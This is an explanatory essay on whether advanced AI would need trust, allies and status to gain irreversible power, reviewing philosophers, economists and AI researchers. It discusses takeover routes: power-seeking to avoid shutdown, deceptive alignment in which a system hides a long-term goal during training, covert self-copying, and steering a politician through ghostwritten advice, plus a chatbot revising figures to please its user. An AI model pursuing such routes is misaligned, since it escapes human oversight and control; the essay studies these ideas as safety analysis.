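# Does intelligence bring power? Whether advanced AI would still depend on trust, coalitions and status

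## What intelligence, status and power mean in this debate

People who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence often discuss AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether by force, by fraud or through a gradual transfer. Many takeover scenarios assume that an AI far more intelligent than people would therefore gain power over them. Critics answer that power comes largely from other people's cooperation, which depends on trust, allies, rank and recognised authority as well as intelligence. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about words, because "intelligence" and "power" can each be reasonably defined in a way that settles the answer.

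A system that is better than any human at science and planning, but has no official position, friends or reputation, could presumably design a better battery or find a flaw in a bank's software. Before anyone builds the battery, somebody with a laboratory has to believe the design is worth a month's work, somebody with money has to pay, and a regulator has to let the factory open. A human newcomer with the same idea and no connections would have to persuade the same people, and many good ideas fail to win their support. By contrast, anyone who finds the software flaw and has an internet connection can use it without anyone else's agreement. Much of the debate is about which of these cases is more typical of how intelligence leads to outcomes.

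No such system exists, but the AI systems of late 2026 can do much more than chat. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, according to Franzen's *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Inside OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, though work that looks finished can still need heavy correction. The systems are still weak at judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable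 Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### The terms

*Intelligence* is ability at mental tasks, averaged over many of them. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the critics, uses the word in much the same way. A colleague who learns new software fastest, spots the mistake in the budget and writes the clearest letters is intelligent in this sense. Someone who is superb only at chess has a narrower ability. Persuading, bargaining and judging the mood of a group are mental tasks too, so they count towards the average, but the definition leaves open whether a system brilliant at mathematics will also be good at them.

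*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against other people's wishes. A landlord who declines to renew a lease has power over the tenant. But power need not involve anyone else. The University of Connecticut page *Overview of Power Concepts* uses "efficacy" for the ability to get done what one wishes, which a woman has if she can mend her own roof. Power over people also doesn't require giving orders. Anderson's *Dimensions of power* summarises the theorist Steven Lukes's scheme, in which the powerful can avoid a clash of interests altogether by shaping what others want.

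*Social standing* is the trust, status, allies and recognised authority that make others cooperate with an agent. These are easy to confuse, but in ordinary life people can have one without the others.

*Trust* is the willingness to rely on someone without checking, as when a family leaves its house keys with a neighbour. *Status* is rank in the eyes of others. It is called prestige when people grant it freely, as junior doctors do when they seek out and copy a surgeon whose patients do well, and dominance when people concede it under pressure, as children do when they give up a swing to a child they fear. *Legitimacy* is a general belief that someone has the right to give orders. Drivers stop when a police officer steps into the road and raises a hand, but they honk at a stranger in ordinary clothes who does the same. A *coalition* is a group of agents who act together to get what none could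 get alone. One tenant who withholds rent over a broken boiler risks eviction, but forty who do it together have a decent chance of getting a new boiler.

Intelligence belongs to the agent, while status depends on other people. A prime minister stranded alone on an island would keep her intelligence but lose her office, because the office consisted of what millions of people believed and expected of one another. Thinking may help an agent earn status, but someone else always has to grant it. We can learn little about status from the usual measures of AI progress. METR's best-known graph shows the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents. METR added that coordinating or competing with others would probably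 make tasks harder.

### The definitional trap

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter combined the common features of definitions that others had proposed into a single definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still reviews it among the leading candidates.

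*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". If intelligence is also defined as the ability to achieve goals, "intelligence brings power" comes very close to "the ability to achieve goals brings the ability to achieve goals", which is true but uninformative about AI. These definitions also make the most powerful ruler of an age its most intelligent person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concedes that a definition he had offered himself would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

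Defenders of the goal-based definition have a fair answer to the Stalin problem. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by success across a wide range of environments, and Stalin succeeded in one, from one position within it. On the prime minister's island, or in a chemistry department, he might do no better than anyone else. Defenders can also count only part of his success as intelligence. One of the informal definitions collected in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) covers only "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which leaves out the army and the secret police. Both answers seem sound, but they remove the ruler's position from the definition, so people again have to argue for the link between intelligence and power.

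At the other extreme, intelligence could mean skill at abstract problems, such as proving theorems, rotating shapes in the mind and planning many moves ahead. Under that definition, "intelligence brings power" is an empirical claim and may well be false. Researchers can check whether the people who score highest also have the most money or hold the highest offices, though not directly whether the pattern continues above the human range. Critics can also build their conclusion into this definition, because if they exclude persuasion and negotiation from intelligence, they will naturally find that intelligence does not bring influence. Defining intelligence as an average over many mental tasks, including social ones, avoids assuming either answer.

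The most trouble comes when "intelligence" shifts from one meaning to the other between an argument's premise and its conclusion. For example, someone might cite test results to show that a system is extremely intelligent, then infer that it will get whatever it aims at. In a related complaint quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and propose to unpack them into capability and power.

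The mathematics in Turner and colleagues shows how far capability and power can come apart, even though their verbal definition sounds so much like Legg and Hutter's. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action at each step and collects rewards. To stand in for a "highly intelligent" agent they take one that follows an optimal policy, which means that it never makes a choice that costs it expected reward. They then measure the power of a *state*, by averaging over many possible goals how well such a flawless agent could do from there:

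$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function (a goal), $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for starting in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

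A small case makes the point. Let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has to take whatever that one state is worth, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move next door and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The agent is equally flawless in both places. Only its position has changed. The paper's everyday version is a person in physical restraints, who has little power however good her judgement. An office, a bank account or a circle of allies is, in these terms, part of an agent's position. (The model has one decision-maker, with everyone else folded into the fixed rules of the environment, so it cannot show how other people would respond to a clever agent's attempts to win them over.)

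### Wentworth's three notions of power

Power needs dividing up too. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, does so in *Three Notions of “Power”* by way of three people.

Wentworth points out that dominance forms a ladder in humans and various other animals: if Bob backs down to Alice, and Carol backs down to Bob, then Carol will also back down to Alice. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, stood at the top of a very large ladder. Yet foreign envoys who came to make a show of submission often left with gifts worth more than those they brought, so his dominance apparently did not get him good terms of trade.

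Bargaining power is the ability to get things from others through exchange. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had this kind of power. Facebook paid $1 billion for the company in 2012, when it had 13 employees. Systrom could presumably buy a great many things, but he commanded hardly anyone. In a large market, bargaining power reduces to a single quantity, money, which makes it so flexible.

During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, the English dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and children by deliberately infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. He knew that milkmaids who had caught cowpox were safe from smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that same year, despite having a kingdom's money and authority. He could not have bought or commanded the remedy, because almost nobody knew of it and a buyer could not have told it from the many fakes. This kind of power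 is not a single quantity, since knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help anyone prove a theorem. Wentworth allows one possible exception, a general skill at solving problems that nobody yet understands.

The system with no office and no friends has plenty of that skill. It has none of the emperor's power, and it can acquire Systrom's only if people will trade with it and let it keep the proceeds. Jesty's knowledge was enough to protect his own household, but protecting a country required convincing other people. Twenty years passed before Edward Jenner popularised the technique, and Jenner met a lot of resistance even after a famous public demonstration.

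Wentworth expects dominance to matter little to advanced AI. He regards it as a simple evolved trick that helps animals of modest intelligence avoid costly fights, and he guesses that an AI's power would look more like bargaining or getting things done. One commenter thought he had this backwards, because dominance underlies defence, law and taxes, while useful insight will become abundant once intelligence does. Wentworth replied that a state can enforce property and contracts and leave the rest to markets, so there would be one layer of dominance with no hierarchy beneath it. But a takeover may need only one layer. The commenter's side also treated credible threats as the core of dominance and the instinct to back down as only a symptom, and credible threats work even on agents with no sense of rank.

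The scheme has no separate place for trust, prestige or legitimacy, which could help explain its leading example. Zhu Di became emperor by overthrowing Zhu Yunwen, who had supposedly held the same top position. Evidently a ruler keeps that position only while enough people, including some who are armed, continue to recognize it.

### From intelligence to irreversible control

The inference in dispute has three steps.

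1. An AI system becomes much more intelligent than any human, which is to say better on average across a wide range of mental tasks.
2. Because of its intelligence, the system gains influence over people, and resources such as money, computers and machines.
3. With that influence and those resources, the system gains control that humans cannot reverse.

The argument also needs a premise about motive, that the system seeks power in the first place. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and so to seek power in their sense. They leave the extension from optimal agents to real, trained systems to future work, and in their introduction they say only that power-seeking agents "might gain power over humans". Seeking power is not enough to gain it, which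 would also require steps 2 and 3.

Step 3 also requires far more than step 2. A billionaire has a lot of influence and resources, but a court can still freeze their accounts. Control becomes irreversible only when nobody is left who could refuse to cooperate, or when refusing no longer makes a difference.

People take four main positions in this debate. The critics hold that power needs cooperation, so a system without social standing will stall at step 2 or soon after, however intelligent it is. One reply is that social skill comes with intelligence, so a system that surpasses humans at science will also surpass them at winning trust and allies. A second is that capability replaces cooperation (substitution), because copies, machines, money or force can do the work for which a human ruler needs followers. A third is that people will choose to give AI systems authority over tasks, resources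 and decisions because it is convenient or profitable (delegation). Someone who expects delegation can agree with the critics about where power comes from and still worry about takeover.

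## The case that power comes from other people's cooperation

The critics' argument goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who held in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are naturally close to equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". A weak man can do this by plotting in secret or by joining with others whom the strong man also threatens. Anyone who relies on strength alone therefore gives the people he frightens a reason to unite against him.

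Hobbes thought minds were even more equal than bodies. He believed practical judgement came from experience, which people gain at the same rate if they spend the same time on the same things, and he left scientific skill out of the comparison because so few people have it. His argument depends on differences in ability being small, so it fails for a system that learns in an afternoon what takes a person years. The point about coalitions still holds: many weaker agents, such as forty tenants facing a landlord, can beat a stronger one if they notice the threat in time and agree on what to do. But if the gap in ability is too large, as it is between forty sheep and a shepherd, the weaker side loses even when its members share the same interests.

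In *Of Man*, the first part of the book, Hobbes also lists what power consists of. The greatest human power is that of many people who have united by consent behind one person, such as the head of a state. Most of the lesser powers also depend on other people. Riches bring a generous man friends and servants, but they expose a miser to envy. A reputation for power is itself power, because people who need protection gather round whoever has it. Science ranks low, since only someone who has learnt a science can recognise it in another person. Jesty's cowpox remedy had the same problem. Hobbes makes an exception for fortifications and engines of war. These depend on mathematics, but anyone can see that a wall holds, so its builder doesn't need the public to follow the reasoning. An AI system that could show a working device would benefit in the same way. Sandra Field argues in *Hobbes and the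 Question of Power* that Hobbes began by treating a person's power as natural faculties and later came to see it as socially constituted.

Three centuries later, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) defined power in *On Violence* as the human ability "to act in concert". Power in this sense belongs to a group, never to an individual, and lasts only as long as the group keeps together. A ruler is "in power" because a number of people have empowered him to act in their name. In her terms, an individual has strength, which the many can always overpower. Violence relies on implements, so up to a point it doesn't require many people.

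Arendt's evidence comes largely from revolutions. Governments have always had weapons so much better than those of rebels that further improvements hardly matter, yet many twentieth-century revolutions succeeded. A government keeps this advantage only while its soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons change hands, which took a few hours in the Hungarian revolution. During the French unrest of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals there. By Arendt's account, he wanted their support and got it by making concessions. If commands had been enough, he could have stayed in Paris. Even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers.

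Part of Arendt's argument is true by definition. If only groups can have power, then a lone AI has none, but we have learnt nothing about what it could do. In the ordinary sense, a gunman who gets someone's wallet has power, though it is narrow and brief. Her factual claim, that no government has ever rested on violence alone, is about governing people. Destroying their ability to act together takes much less support, and she accepts that violence can always do it. She thinks Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin's Russia.

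She also names robot soldiers as the development that could overturn even the claim about governments. They would remove the human factor, she writes, and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), an earlier version of the text, repeated a forecast that they would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The date was badly wrong, but her theory depends on soldiers who can refuse an order, and an army of obedient machines would take that condition away.

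### Rulers, physicists and board games

Patel (2026) applies much the same idea to AI in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He begins by observing that if intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. He suspects that intelligence may correlate even less with extreme power than height does, though he gives no figure for either.

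Patel argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate with you. His example is Donald Trump, who has a great deal of authority because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. A rival who reasoned better than Trump in every way but didn't hold his office couldn't order an aircraft carrier to move.

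Patel blames games such as Go and Diplomacy for the expectation that intelligence alone brings power, because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and rewarded it. Diplomacy's seven players do have to negotiate and win one another's trust, but they start with roughly equal forces, and nobody has a billion dollars or forty years of favours to call in. Since their positions differ so little, skill decides who wins. An AI that wins at Diplomacy has shown that it can plan and persuade among equals, but outside the game it would start with no vote and no office.

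Patel's last step is about training. Developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks correlates strongly with power. He thinks people tend to confuse an AI that is superb at science and technology with an AI that seeks power. He accepts that the second could exist, and says a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. This step therefore applies only to current training. It would no longer hold if developers started training systems to run election campaigns or negotiate mergers, which many customers would presumably pay for. It also assumes that skill at coding doesn't carry over to politics.

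### One input among several

One of Patel's readers asked whether ten extra IQ points would make Trump more effective, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argued that intelligence alone does not determine who gains extreme power. Intelligence could still matter a lot, alongside charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk.

A toy calculation bears this out. Suppose that power $P$ depends equally on intelligence $I$ and three unrelated traits, such as charisma, and measure everything in standard deviations from the average:

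$$P=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(I+T_1+T_2+T_3)$$

The factor of one half keeps $P$ on the same scale as the traits. The most powerful person in a million has a $P$ of about 4.75. People with that score have an average $I$ of half that, about 2.4, so more than 8,000 people in the million are more intelligent than that person. Intelligence still counts as much as any other trait in this model. Patel's observation about physicists refutes the view that only intelligence matters, but it isn't evidence that intelligence matters little.

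The same formula has an alarming consequence for AI. Take a system that is only average on the other three traits but has an $I$ of 10. Its $P$ is 5, more than the most powerful human in a million. Enough intelligence makes up for anything. But the inputs might multiply instead, with each one measured upwards from zero:

$$P=I\times T_1\times T_2\times T_3$$

If trust is one of these traits, then under the second formula a system that nobody trusts has no power, however intelligent it is. The critics need something like this formula. Arendt gives good reasons to think it holds for human rulers, none of whom has governed alone. But human evidence can hardly show whether it holds for AI, because no human has ever had an $I$ of 10, and the two formulas can give similar results over the human range. The critics and their opponents disagree less about how rulers gained power than about whether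 an agent unlike any ruler so far would still need trust.

### What made humans powerful

People who expect intelligence to bring power often point to chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes an analogy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has used: humans resemble chimps but are substantially smarter, and humans now control the chimps' future. The post objects that this is a sample of one. The writer David Chapman disputes the history, saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says technologies that made a large difference began to pile up only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture accumulated rather than because people became smarter. In his view, the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not follow a rise in innate intelligence either.

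The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, make a similar case. They credit the scientific revolution with something like a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, achieved with the brains of hunter-gatherers. Newton got further than Archimedes, they think, because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. His talent did little for his own position, but a country with lots of Trevithicks could build an empire. (Patel adds, citing the economist Garett Jones, that IQ predicts the fortunes of nations much better than those of individuals.)

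Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that accumulated tools, not greater raw ability, have already made humans superintelligent by the standards of their pre-technological ancestors, and that AI is one more tool. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and any effect on society, with the benefits and risks arriving when people deploy the systems.

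Chapman's claim of parity is probably too strong. Long before anyone farmed, people with fire and spears had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. Culture also requires a mind that can learn it and pass it on. Human brains have about three times the mass of chimpanzee brains, and since the two lineages split some six million years ago, humans have acquired language and deliberate teaching. Intelligence seems to have been necessary, but its benefits took a very long time to build up because each generation could add only a little to the stock of knowledge.

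Humanity needed millennia to gather that stock of knowledge, but an AI system has much of it from the start because developers train language models on a large share of what people have written. Barak and Edelman assume a trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text and estimate that an average worker reads and hears about two million tokens a year. At that rate, a person would need half a million years to get through the training text. (They print five million, which looks like a slip.) The historical argument is stronger for things that training cannot supply, such as laboratories, factories and people willing to work together.

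The tool argument also has a gap. If power comes from tools, it goes to whoever directs them, and until recently only people could do that. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future, but the history of steam and electricity can't establish that they are right, because no earlier technology could pursue a goal for hours without an operator. They also present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction, and a prescription that people should keep AI under control. The prescription may be excellent, but it doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true. *AI is not normal technology* raises the related objection that they infer continuity with past technologies from the gradual arrival of AI's effects, but something quite new can also arrive slowly.

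### Long-range strategy

Someone can accept that AI systems will act for themselves and still doubt that they would out-plan everyone else. Barak and Edelman assume, for the sake of argument, that someone builds an AI far superior to today's humans in many fields, but they argue that it would face humans with AI tools of their own.

They sort work by how soon anyone can judge it. An engineer can check a bridge design or a piece of software almost as soon as it is delivered, so they class such work as short-term. A strategy for a company or a country is long-term because it can take years to tell whether it worked. Humans would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals outclassed people who use only short-term AI in several key domains.

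Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence would give advanced AI much advantage in long-term planning, because the world is so hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model is far more accurate than a crude one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods until it does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect the same pattern in politics and business, where large numbers of people react to one another. They cite a human parallel from Swedish army tests, in which the heads of large companies scored lower than doctors, who earn about a third as much.

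Barak and Edelman then compare two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser suggests a move and explains it in terms the boss can check, such as that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. An AI chief executive pursues a strategy that has no short explanation, as when a chess program gives up its queen on the basis of an enormous tree of possible replies. The board would have to follow it blindly, perhaps for years, and Barak and Edelman think a savvy board would refuse. Hobbes's remark about the sciences applies here too, because people who can't recognise a plan's merit won't cooperate more when the plan is better.

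Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train AI systems for long projects. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and developers reward the ones that work. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. At a risk of 1% per step, a ten-step project succeeds about 90% of the time and a thousand-step project about 0.004% of the time, which leaves very little success to learn from. They were writing in the days of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Agents can now finish research assignments of several hours, which weakens the argument, but these assignments are still far shorter than a ten-year plan.

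An agent can also get ahead by keeping its options open instead of predicting events, and in the model of Turner and colleagues, most goals give it reason to do so. A system could gather money and access to computers without knowing what it would need them for, then react faster than its rivals when something unexpected happened. Chaos disrupts elaborate plans more than quick reactions. One reader of Barak and Edelman's blog objected that an AI needs to find only one kind of long-range plan with a significant advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind. Another pointed out that science has long-term programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture when the outline's usefulness was far from obvious, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. An AI scientist with only short-term goals might miss such work.

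A reply to Barak and Edelman on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, raises a more damaging problem, known as deceptive alignment. A system that happens to acquire a long-term goal during training has a reason to perform well, so that training won't change the goal. From outside, it looks like a good short-term tool. The AI helpers that should even up the contest might then not be on the human side. Barak and Edelman allow in a footnote that training on short tasks might produce long-term goals by accident. They expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI built to care about the long term, and much of their argument depends on that expectation.

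They are also sceptical about social manipulation, because being much more intelligent than a dog does little to help a person talk it out of a bone. But even if the dog keeps the bone, its owner still decides where it lives and what it eats.

### One brain or thousands

The critics mostly picture an AI as one clever newcomer among several billion people. A reader of Patel's essay objected that a single human on the savannah isn't very powerful, but a large enough group is, and that a single AI is already a group. It can copy itself, and the copies can share memories and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). AI systems also face far fewer barriers in communicating with each other than with people.

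In a longer reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay was reposted, a commenter argues that people have to combine different abilities to achieve anything large, so power goes to whoever can direct the group. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless with people, and Trump has authority but, in the commenter's view, little sense of what physics and technology would let him do with it. An AI could in principle have both kinds of understanding. The commenter also imagines it working with thousands of near-identical copies that share its goals, as many as the available computing power can run, so it wouldn't need to recruit anyone.

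The replies turn the critics' own premise against them. If power is the ability to act in concert, a few thousand copies that reliably do so have a fair claim to it, and they include no soldiers who might change their minds. Hobbes counted servants and friends as power because they are "strengths united". In the multiplying formula, the trust that copies have in each other might fill the place of trust from humans, at least for work that the copies can do themselves, such as research or writing software. (All this assumes that the copies keep the same goals, which the commenter takes for granted.)

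Copies cannot supply everything that followers do. They can't make a court recognise a contract or make citizens feel bound by an order. A president whose only supporters were ten thousand loyal clones would be well staffed but unable to govern a country. Copies also need computers, and whoever owns those can switch them off, so to begin with the number of copies depends on the owner consenting or not noticing. A system that copies itself unnoticed is using Hobbes's other method, the secret plot, which needs no human allies.

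Patel's forecast is closer to his readers' view than you might expect from his argument. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink the world. An automated firm is also a collective, and the reader who mentioned the savannah agreed that collectives were the right thing to consider, but didn't find that reassuring. Such a firm would still need customers, banks and courts, and as long as these are human or run by humans, they could refuse to deal with it.

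## Robin Hanson on status, rhetoric and rival AI systems

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, has argued against sudden AI takeover since 2008. His argument is about competition, and it would work about as well if nobody cared about status. He also writes often about why people with good ideas lose to people with good connections, but he doesn't argue that AI systems won't gain power because power depends on status and they have none.

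### Status, social skills, drive and judgement

In "Status and Social Skill Bias", a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson divides the causes of success into four. *Status* covers looks, money, fame, family, connections, credentials, charisma and wit. This is broader than how others rank a person, since wit is partly an ability. *Social skills* include flattering, befriending, projecting power and making people feel heard. *Drive* is energy and persistence. *Judgement* is making good choices about whatever the person leads, such as its designs, arguments and strategy. People who imagine an AI outthinking everyone mostly have judgement in mind.

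Hanson's table estimates, in per cent, how much each factor matters for short-term success in five areas of life. He estimates that judgement matters least in politics and culture. One reader summed up the results as showing that status matters more in politics, culture and intellectual life than in business and innovation. Hanson also ran polls, in which respondents most wanted judgement to matter and least wanted status to matter.

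The percentages are weak evidence because Hanson got them by asking three language models for estimates and taking the medians, not by measuring actual careers. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that language models make things up to agree with the user, and that such output "is no evidence of anything".

Kimi's *Short‑Term Leadership Selection*, a published chat with the chatbot Kimi, bears the reader out. One of its prompts has the same wording as a prompt that Hanson quotes in *Why Sheep Need Pigs in Sheepdog’s Clothing*, the post before the one with four factors. The chat leaves out drive and asks how much the other three matter for leaders. Here is the percentage that Kimi gave to judgement each time:

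| Kind of leader | First answer | After the user asked about the short run only | After the user questioned the figures for intellectuals and innovators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Politics | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Cultural activism | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Intellectual life | 65 | 35 | 25 |
| Innovation | 65 | 40 | 30 |

Kimi searched the web before its last answer. In the cleanest causal study it found, receiving a prestigious appointment raised citations to papers that scientists had already written by about 12%. The papers hadn't changed, so the gain came from status. The gain was modest, but Kimi still cut judgement's share for intellectuals by ten points, mostly because of other studies about hiring and funding. In its displayed reasoning, Kimi had also guessed that the questioner was Hanson or someone like him. Hanson says he specified the short term because language models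 tend to idealise. That is a fair worry, but we can't use it to tell which column is right. Only the ranking, with politics and culture at the bottom, stayed the same in all three rounds.

### Trust without checking

Hanson thinks status matters so much because people let high-status leaders run things without holding them to concrete measures of performance. This explanation for the ranking doesn't depend on the table. In *We Trust The Statusful*, he points out that people choose doctors, lawyers and fund managers mainly by status, though they could ask for track records or for contracts that pay by results. When he polled people about criminal justice, they trusted prosecutors more than police and judges more than prosecutors, and they even trusted the executives whose pardons overrule judges.

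Some people answer that judges have better incentives. Hanson replies that society chose those incentives and could give the police the same ones. But judges also hear both sides and usually give reasons in public, while a police officer may have to decide in seconds, so people may partly be trusting the procedure rather than the rank.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson traces the habit to copying. Humans outdid other species by copying one another's behaviour, which would not have worked if they had copied people at random. Prestige was the first good clue to whom they should copy, and he thinks people still rely on it where better clues exist. He suspects that prestige also makes hierarchy bearable, because people dislike being dominated but happily defer to prestige. In *Why Sheep Need Pigs*, he suggests that the main function of managers may therefore be to seem prestigious enough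 that workers feel all right about taking orders.

The same post lists ideas that did badly until someone of higher status took them up. Doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's advice to wash their hands until Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister reintroduced it. Geologists dismissed continental drift partly because Alfred Wegener was an outsider. Hanson thinks a low-status advocate can harm an idea, because leaders prefer ideas they can claim as their own. But his examples are hand-picked, and some have other explanations, such as Wegener's lack of a convincing account of what could move a continent.

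Hanson thinks argument has less influence than people suppose. *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Simler, is about motives that people hide from others and from themselves. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Hanson said that conversation is more plausibly a way to show off one's "backpack of tools and skills" than an exchange of useful information, as people like to describe it. If people talked mainly to exchange information, they would be eager to listen and reluctant to give away what they know, but in most meetings they compete to speak. The book argues that people also voice political opinions partly to show loyalty to their side. If so, a sound argument can fail because accepting it would make the listener look disloyal.

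### What this would mean for an AI

Hanson does not apply these ideas to AI systems in these posts, so applying them here is an inference. A brilliant system with no office and no friends has plenty of judgement and, since it doesn't tire, drive. If Hanson is right, these would help it more in innovation than in politics. It could draw up a better work schedule than any manager and still lack whatever makes staff accept orders.

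His examples also suggest a way round the obstacle. Handwashing spread once famous men put their names to it. An AI system could supply a senator with speeches, bills and strategy and let her take the credit, as leaders prefer. She would still hold the seat and could stop taking its advice, but she might not feel able to if her rivals all had similar advisers.

People's tendency to trust without checking could also help an AI system that acquired prestige. If people came to see AI systems as the best source of medical advice, Hanson's account implies that many would also trust them on other subjects without looking very hard at the results. The closest he comes to saying this is his median estimate, quoted in *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, that 12% of voters in the 2028 US presidential election will consult a language model.

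Hanson wants institutions that reward judgement, above all *futarchy*, in which elected representatives set the goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to reach them. A betting market pays whoever is right, whether or not they have a degree or a pleasant manner. This is a good reason to like such markets, but it also means that Hanson's reforms would remove much of the barrier that status now poses to an AI system with superb judgement and no allies.

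### The betterness explosion

Hanson's other line of argument concerns the local intelligence explosion, or "foom", in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world combined. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the typical story, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds a big innovation in AI software design and applies it to its own system.

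*The Betterness Explosion* (2011) parodies this story. Hanson imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. Before long he is better at business, elections and war, and could rule the world. We don't worry about this because "better" is only a word for many different things we want, and making a better cup of tea has little to do with building a better army. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same kind of word.

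Commenters on Overcoming Bias disputed the comparison. One said that a general theory of betterness is incoherent, while a mechanism that supports many kinds of intelligent behaviour is perfectly possible, and improving it would raise performance in all of them. Another pointed out that engineers could manage without a theory. They could add some artificial neurons to a digital brain and keep the change if it ran mazes better. Both objections seem right to methodical readers of the parody, which makes the explosion look silly without showing that intelligence lacks a common mechanism.

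Hanson makes the argument seriously in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought AI would probably go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within years at most, perhaps within days. He expected that the first project to get there would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Hanson argues that a brain does mental tasks by combining many specialised modules. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and he argues that this pattern would appear even without a single underlying ability, if the modules varied independently. If each task used a random half of a large pool of equally important modules, any two tasks would share about half their modules, and scores on them would have a correlation of about 0.5. To become much better at innovation in general, a system would need better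 versions of thousands of modules, which Hanson thinks is far too much work for one project.

The rest of the world is also trying to improve its software. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for its next project and lets others build on the result. Keeping the improvement secret would deny it to rivals, but the team would give up that income. Better software may well help people write software faster, but if it does so for everyone, nobody gains much of a lead.

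Some arithmetic shows how large a lead the story needs. A project that starts with a fraction $s$ of the world's resources has to double them about

$$n=\log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

more times than everyone else does before it matches everyone else combined. If it starts with one part in 100,000, $n$ is about 17. To finish in six weeks, it would have to double its resources every two and a half days, in a world economy that takes about fifteen years to double.

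Hanson's best-known illustration is about a blacksmith. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. The blacksmith would then stand in the town square and wave it about, commanding everyone to bow down. In fact industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. Hanson expects superintelligence to be spread out in the same way. (Industry did let some countries conquer others, however, so power can be spread over thousands of workshops and still be very unequal.)

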